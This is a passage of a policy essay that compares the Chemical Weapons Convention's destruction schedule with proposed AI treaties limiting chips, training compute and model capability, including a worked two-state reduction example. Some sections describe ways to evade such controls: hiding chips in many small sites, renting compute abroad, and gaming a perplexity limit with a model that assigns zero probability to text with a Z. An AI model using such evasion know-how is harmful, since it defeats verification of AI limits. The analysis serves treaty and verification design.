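The evidence is limited because governments that waited for a rival may not have said so. It would have been an embarrassing reason to give for a delay, since the Convention doesn't accept it. South Korea's reasons are not public. A government that wanted to wait could also have stopped its plants for a few years and blamed the machinery. But India and South Korea finished within their first extensions of the final date, and the American programme took about as long as the Pentagon had predicted in 2008, so a deliberate pause seems unlikely.

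One possible reason the gap mattered so little is that the weapons were no longer worth much to their owners. According to the Arms Control Association's 2008 collection, states no longer saw them as a "viable means of warfare". Much of the American and Russian stock was decades old, and the people living near it wanted it gone. Since the 1980s, American law had required the destruction of most of the US stock. A rival's delay gave such owners no reason to keep paying to guard leaking shells.

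South Korea provides the best evidence for this explanation. It destroyed its whole stockpile even though it borders North Korea, which has never joined the Convention and which the South Korean government believes to have thousands of tons of chemical weapons. No possessor had a greater need for a chemical deterrent, but South Korea evidently preferred to rely on conventional forces and its American ally. The other large holders, Russia, the United States and India, also had a substitute in their nuclear weapons.

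But chemical weapons were still useful to some, as Syria's sarin attacks on civilians showed. They have little military value when well-equipped armies face one another, and those were the armies that had declared stockpiles.

Inspection probably helped as well, because other governments could see that Russia's remaining weapons were in declared bunkers, that inspectors were visiting them, and that the total was falling every year. A delay caused by lack of money was less alarming to them than a secretive one would have been. Director-General Uzumcu encouraged a charitable view of the delay in 2011 when he said that the drafters had perhaps underestimated the effort required.

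Another explanation, which gives the treaty less credit, is that slowing down would have achieved nothing for a small holder. If India had kept 500 tons until Russia was ready, Russia would hardly have hurried, and India would have been in breach. Threatening to stop only makes sense for a state whose weapons the late party fears. Only the United States was in that position, and the Convention no longer contained the clause that would have entitled it to wait.

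The states in the table were also the ones most willing to disarm. A government that feared being left without chemical weapons next to an armed neighbour could stay out of the convention, and some did. By 2014 Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt and North Korea had not signed. Slow destruction in Russia and Kentucky doesn't explain these absences. In the Middle East, the main obstacle was still Israel's nuclear weapons, and no schedule for destroying mustard and sarin could have removed that obstacle.

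## Drafting an order of reductions for AI

The Convention's negotiators argued for years about the order of destruction, but they agreed that no chemical weapons would remain at the end. People who want to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) by agreement don't share an end point. They differ on what to limit, and most want to keep much of the technology in use. Even so, several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would take effect in stages or stop some developers before others, so they raise the same dispute about who goes first.

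Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model for users. An agreement could therefore limit the chips, the computation used in training, or the abilities of the finished model.

### What the proposals would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to build AI far smarter than people. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto decisions. States would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve smaller runs above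 10^22.

The treaty would require every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. States could keep these chips and continue running existing AI models. This would gather chips in fewer places without reducing their number, although the treaty's council could limit annual chip production and make a violator give up hardware.

Scher and colleagues borrow much from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They model their challenge inspections on it, cite its declarations of production plants, and adapt its procedure for clarifying doubts, with five days to reply instead of ten. But they do not cite its order of destruction as a precedent for their limits on training and chips. For limits below what states already have, they point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991, which barred the United States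 and the Soviet Union from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each.

Other works on AI use the Convention for different purposes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips with enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons, as things to keep out of dangerous hands. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes a case study of the OPCW that covers verification of destruction and the suspension of a violator's rights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for a "pause button" for AI and lists material on compliance and challenge inspections among its references.

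Scher and colleagues discuss one option that resembles an order of destruction. States would declare and consolidate data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and so on down. The largest sites come first because they are the easiest to find, and the order isn't based on the balance between states. However, owners of smaller sites would have more time to hide their chips.

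OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a much shorter proposal on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

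That is too harsh, but the proposal does run in the opposite direction from a destruction schedule, since its ceiling rises over time. It could still have a levelling effect. If every company accepts the same ceiling, the leader reaches it first and has to stop, while the others may continue until they catch up. According to Constantin, OpenAI's leaders argued that cautious companies need shared rules so as not to be left behind, and said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The principle of undiminished security addresses the same worry among states.

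### Counting chips, computation or ability

Chips are the closest thing in AI to tons of chemical agent, because inspectors can see and count them. Scher and colleagues measure them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one H100, or 989 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. A chip that is twice as fast counts as two. China and Belgium wanted a weighted unit for chemical weapons too, but for chips negotiators can take the weights from engineering measurements instead of arguing about lethal doses.

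The weighting stops a state from meeting its target by scrapping a million slow chips and keeping the fast ones. But it leaves out memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data, which also affect training. Scher and colleagues write that, with the methods of 2025, chips connected by slow cables could run models but were of little use for training them. A chip's danger therefore depends partly on its cables, much as the military value of nerve agent depended on whether it was in a shell or a storage tank.

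Broken chips are another problem. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. This is a sensible way to stop a state from writing off chips it has hidden. But in a schedule of reductions, a state could meet its first targets by destroying chips that had already failed, as the Soviet Union could have met part of its 1999 target by destroying chemicals left over from the Second World War.

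Training computation is easy to define and suits a ban on large new projects. But nobody can destroy computation that a developer has already used, so a treaty can cap it but can't reduce it like a stockpile. A fixed ceiling also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now. To hold ability constant, negotiators would have to lower a ceiling of 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 over those three years.

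A limit on computation also does nothing about models that already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, but that assumption has quickly become outdated. Cutting the number of chips would restrict this automated work as well as training, which is a strong reason to prefer chips as the unit.

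The most direct approach would be to measure ability itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gives the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN to the N pieces of text that actually come next. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is:

L = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) / N

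A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If the probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, so lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. The latest models are below 0.8, the range in which Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge.

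Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

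Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would treat them as equals, just as measuring by weight alone treats mustard and VX as equals. Lorica adds that Anthropic thinks such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

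Companies might also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that could avoid the letter Z altogether. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and some changes to training would be hard to classify as cheating.

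Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than no limit, and that it could improve with use. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a commentator at METR, which evaluates AI models. The commentator considers perplexity a much better guide than computation alone, because so much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

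A more basic problem with using measures of ability in an order of reductions is that a percentage change in the measure isn't the same percentage change in ability. GPT-4's loss is 8 per cent lower than GPT-3.5's, but this doesn't make it 8 per cent more capable, and a model that scores 149 isn't 17 per cent more capable than one that scores 127. Such measures can rank models, which is enough for a common ceiling but not for a rule that every state must give up 20 per cent of its ability by year five. Proportional reductions would therefore have to be measured in chips, with separate rules for any limits on training or ability.

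### What a state could declare

Under the draft treaty, each state would give inspectors a register of its large clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave possessor states only 30 days to declare their weapons, but those weapons were in military depots, while AI chips are spread among private companies that buy, rent and resell them.

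Whether anybody could check the register depends heavily on the size of the data centres. Scher and colleagues think that those with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, because of their buildings and demand for power, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A state hiding 200,000 chips would therefore do better to put them in 200 small sites than in 20 larger ones, although many more people would then have to keep the secret.

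As with chemical weapons, a schedule based on the declared baseline would leave hidden chips untouched. But hidden chips become more useful as training methods improve, whereas a hidden shell at best keeps its strength. If progress continued at the rate of the 2024 estimate, 200,000 hidden chips could do three years from now what 5.4 million can do today. Some would break down in the meantime, and their owner would find it hard to order spares from the usual supplier.

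Negotiators would also have to decide which state each chip is assigned to. The draft treaty assigns chips to the state with jurisdiction over their location, so a state could meet its target by closing data centres at home and renting computing power abroad. Chemical weapons did not pose this problem because they cannot be rented and used remotely. Inspectors would have to record each data centre's customers as well as its contents.

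A declaration of ability would be even harder to check. Companies measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Larsen and colleagues believe that an outside body could fairly easily prepare a common test. But that body would need access to the companies' best unreleased models, which are among their most valuable secrets.

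Evaluators have already had some access of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how they examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. This concern is reasonable, because an inspector who understands why a model is so capable may learn something valuable to a rival, whereas counting shells doesn't teach an inspector how to make better ones.

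Outsiders therefore have to trust the evaluator. That may be acceptable for a company that wants a second opinion, but it would be much harder for a government to accept when deciding whether to destroy its own chips based on a rival's figures.

Anthropic proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. It also plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. The figures on computing power would be especially useful for a baseline, since they could show how many chips serve customers and how many are used to develop the next model. But a company can reassign chips between these uses much faster than inspectors can revise a treaty schedule.

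### Destroying chips and copying weights

Chips can meet the Convention's standard of essentially irreversible destruction. Workers can shred them while inspectors watch. The draft treaty provides for a certificate of destruction and forbids salvaging parts without permission. The reduction is permanent as long as nobody makes new chips.

Model weights are different because they are only data. A company can delete its copy in front of inspectors, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. Deletion is pointless for models whose weights the developers have released to the public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, many of them openly available. They accept that people will keep using these models and propose to ban only further training of them that uses more than 10^23 operations.

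Training methods are just as hard to eliminate. A state that destroyed three quarters of its chips would still have its engineers and their knowledge, and could rebuild quickly if it could buy hardware. An order of reductions for AI could therefore limit the means of building and running models, but not reduce the stock of existing models. In this respect, AI chips are more like the plants that produce chemical weapons than the weapons themselves.

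States could also switch chips off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off. This is much quicker than destruction and preserves the hardware in case the agreement fails or its members decide to relax it. But a government that left the agreement could switch its chips back on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states had destroyed their chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still decided against destruction on that scale, because they think inspectors can monitor working chips well enough and the chips have great value in permitted uses.

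### Two states with eight million and two million chips

In a hypothetical example, State A has 8 million H100-equivalents and State B has 2 million, and neither is hiding any or buying more. They agree to three years of reductions. Under proportional reduction, each destroys a quarter of its declared baseline every year. Under equal-level reduction, A destroys 2 million chips a year until it is level with B.

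| End of year | Proportional: millions left in A / B | Equal-level: millions left in A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
| 1 | 6 / 1.5 | 6 / 2 |
| 2 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| 3 | 2 / 0.5 | 2 / 2 |

State A destroys the same 6 million chips in both cases. The argument is entirely about whether B destroys 1.5 million or none.

State B would object to proportional cuts, because A would keep four times as many chips throughout. If a state needs at least a million chips to build a leading model, B would lose that ability in year three and A never would, so B would be giving up chips under an agreement that secures A's lead. France made this complaint on behalf of small holders in the 1980s. The threshold in AI is even less certain than the French figure of 1,000 tons, however, and it would fall as methods improved.

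State A would object to equal-level cuts because it would give up a large advantage while its rival gave up nothing. Its government would have to defend this to voters and to the companies that own the chips. American law requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 6 million H100s would have cost about $187.5 billion new. Used chips are worth less, but even a quarter of that sum would exceed the 2014 estimate of roughly $39 billion for destroying the American chemical stockpile.

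Other countries might side with A on this point. If they fear what anyone could do with so many chips, they will care more about the total number left than about the ratio. That total is 2.5 million after proportional cuts and 4 million after equal-level cuts. A third state with 1.9 million chips would also gain a lot from the equal-level rule, because it would be nearly level with both A and B without destroying anything.

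The two rules create different incentives before the agreement begins. If B expects proportional cuts, it has a reason to buy another 2 million chips before the baseline date, because it would then finish with 1 million instead of 500,000. Under the equal-level rule, it would have to destroy the extra chips by the end of year three. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by choosing a baseline date in the past, if they had reliable records for that date.

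The American–Soviet agreement of 1990 offers a compromise. Both states could first halve their stocks, A to 4 million chips and B to 1 million, and A could then come down to 1 million as well. B would have to show early that it was serious by destroying half of its chips, and A would keep its advantage until it had watched B do so. The risk for B is that A stops after the first step, when A still has four times as many chips. A clause that let either state slow down to the other's pace would not help B much, because B would already have done its share.

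### Stopping production first

The example works only if nobody is buying chips. If, for illustration, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubled every nine months, it would grow sixteenfold in three years. The Convention gave possessor states the same three years to destroy their first 1 per cent of Category 1 weapons.

If A buys 400,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of the agreement and B buys 100,000, at this assumed rate A would add about 23.1 million over three years and B about 5.8 million. A first milestone of 1 per cent would require A to destroy 80,000. Even if A destroyed 6 million chips, as in the table, it would have about 25 million at the end, more than three times as many as at the start. If sales did not grow, A would still add 4.8 million chips, which would offset most of the cut.

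The Convention ended production of chemical weapons at once. An agreement on AI chips would also have to halt production before the first reduction, or on the same day at the latest. Otherwise inspectors could truthfully certify that millions of chips had been destroyed while the total rose every month.

The draft treaty is more permissive. It halts production only at factories that inspectors can't monitor, and sends all other new chips to declared facilities. Its council may limit annual output to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. These rules suit an agreement that monitors how people use chips, but in an agreement to reduce their number, each new chip would have to replace old chips with at least as much computing power. That requires a reliable register, so it would be easier to check a complete halt at first, followed by replacement once the register is working.

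Halting chip production is probably more practical than finding every existing chip. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and that two or three companies supply most of the memory they need. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch than there are data centres. But China is developing its own supply chain, and Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest modelling this on the arrangement under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

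State B has a reason to refuse a production halt, which would freeze A's four-to-one advantage when B might be hoping to catch up. Equal-level cuts, unlike proportional ones, would give B something in return. The equal-level rule would therefore matter more in an agreement that started with a halt, even if A disliked the rule.

A halt would also start to reduce stocks by itself, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If a fifth of each state's original chips wore out every year, both stocks would fall by 60 per cent in three years without anyone having to destroy chips, leaving A with 3.2 million and B with 800,000. The real decline would probably be slower, because owners who can't buy replacements will look after the chips they have, and because most chips would still be fairly new if sales had been growing fast before the halt.

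### A schedule for a technology in daily use

A schedule with dates and quantities would have some advantages over a general promise to be careful. Governments could check, with help from satellites, whether a rival had closed a data centre by an agreed date. Even small first cuts could show that inspectors were getting access. Larger cuts by the leader would give the follower a reason to join, and any agreement would need both the United States and China.

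Reducing in stages also leaves time to improve monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure devices for monitoring chips remotely would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to monitor the chips on site, or the chips would have to be switched off. A schedule could begin with large data centres and extend to smaller ones as monitoring improved. It could also allow for good-faith delays, such as those caused by a shortage of inspectors or a dispute over compensation.

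But the Convention dealt with weapons that their owners no longer much wanted. Businesses and hospitals use AI chips, as do developers of dangerous models, and the chips' owners earn money from them. Unlike a state destroying its sarin, a state destroying its chips would lose medical research and part of its economy as well as a weapon. An order of reductions could exempt chips reserved for approved uses, but each exemption would need continuous monitoring because the same chips could also be used to develop dangerous models.

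Better algorithms could undo the cuts even without new chips. If training became three times as efficient each year, the 2 million chips that A still had after three years could do as much to train a model of a given ability as 54 million could today. To keep its training capability constant, A would have to destroy two thirds of its remaining chips every year, leaving about 296,000 after three years. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress.

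The pace may have increased since the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's capability index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The index measures more than efficiency, so the finding doesn't give a new rate for the calculation, but it makes a fixed schedule of chip numbers look riskier.

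Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting research into more efficient training, which they admit is controversial and would normally be a bad idea. Without such restrictions, Larsen and colleagues warn, companies under a limit on loss would build up improvements they were not allowed to use. A company could then make much of the progress the limit had prevented very quickly if the limit loosened or the company broke it. The same would apply to states with a limit on chips, whereas destroying chemical weapons leaves no such reserve.

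The most serious difficulty is that even a short delay could matter in AI. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They also warned that AI able to do AI research might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Other members of the Convention could tolerate Russia's ten-year delay because the late weapons were in bunkers under inspection. A state that gave up its chips a year late could spend that year training models on them, and might no longer need them by the time it handed them over.

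An agreement could require states to switch chips off first and destroy them later. Inspectors could confirm within days that a large data centre had shut down, and destruction, which takes longer, could follow an annual schedule. This would reduce the danger from a late party, provided that inspectors controlled whether the chips could be switched back on. But it would also leave millions of intact chips in storage for a year or more, and a government that seized them could be using them again long before anyone else had rebuilt.

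How much to destroy depends on where the reductions should end, and the proposals give no number for that. Scher and colleagues would keep restrictions until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI safe, which could take decades. Altman and Brockman want limits that loosen as safeguards improve. If a government expects the limits to loosen in two or three years, it will prefer to store its chips and will suspect any rival that does the same. If the limits last for decades, most of today's chips will wear out anyway, and control over chip factories will matter much more than the order in which states empty their data centres.
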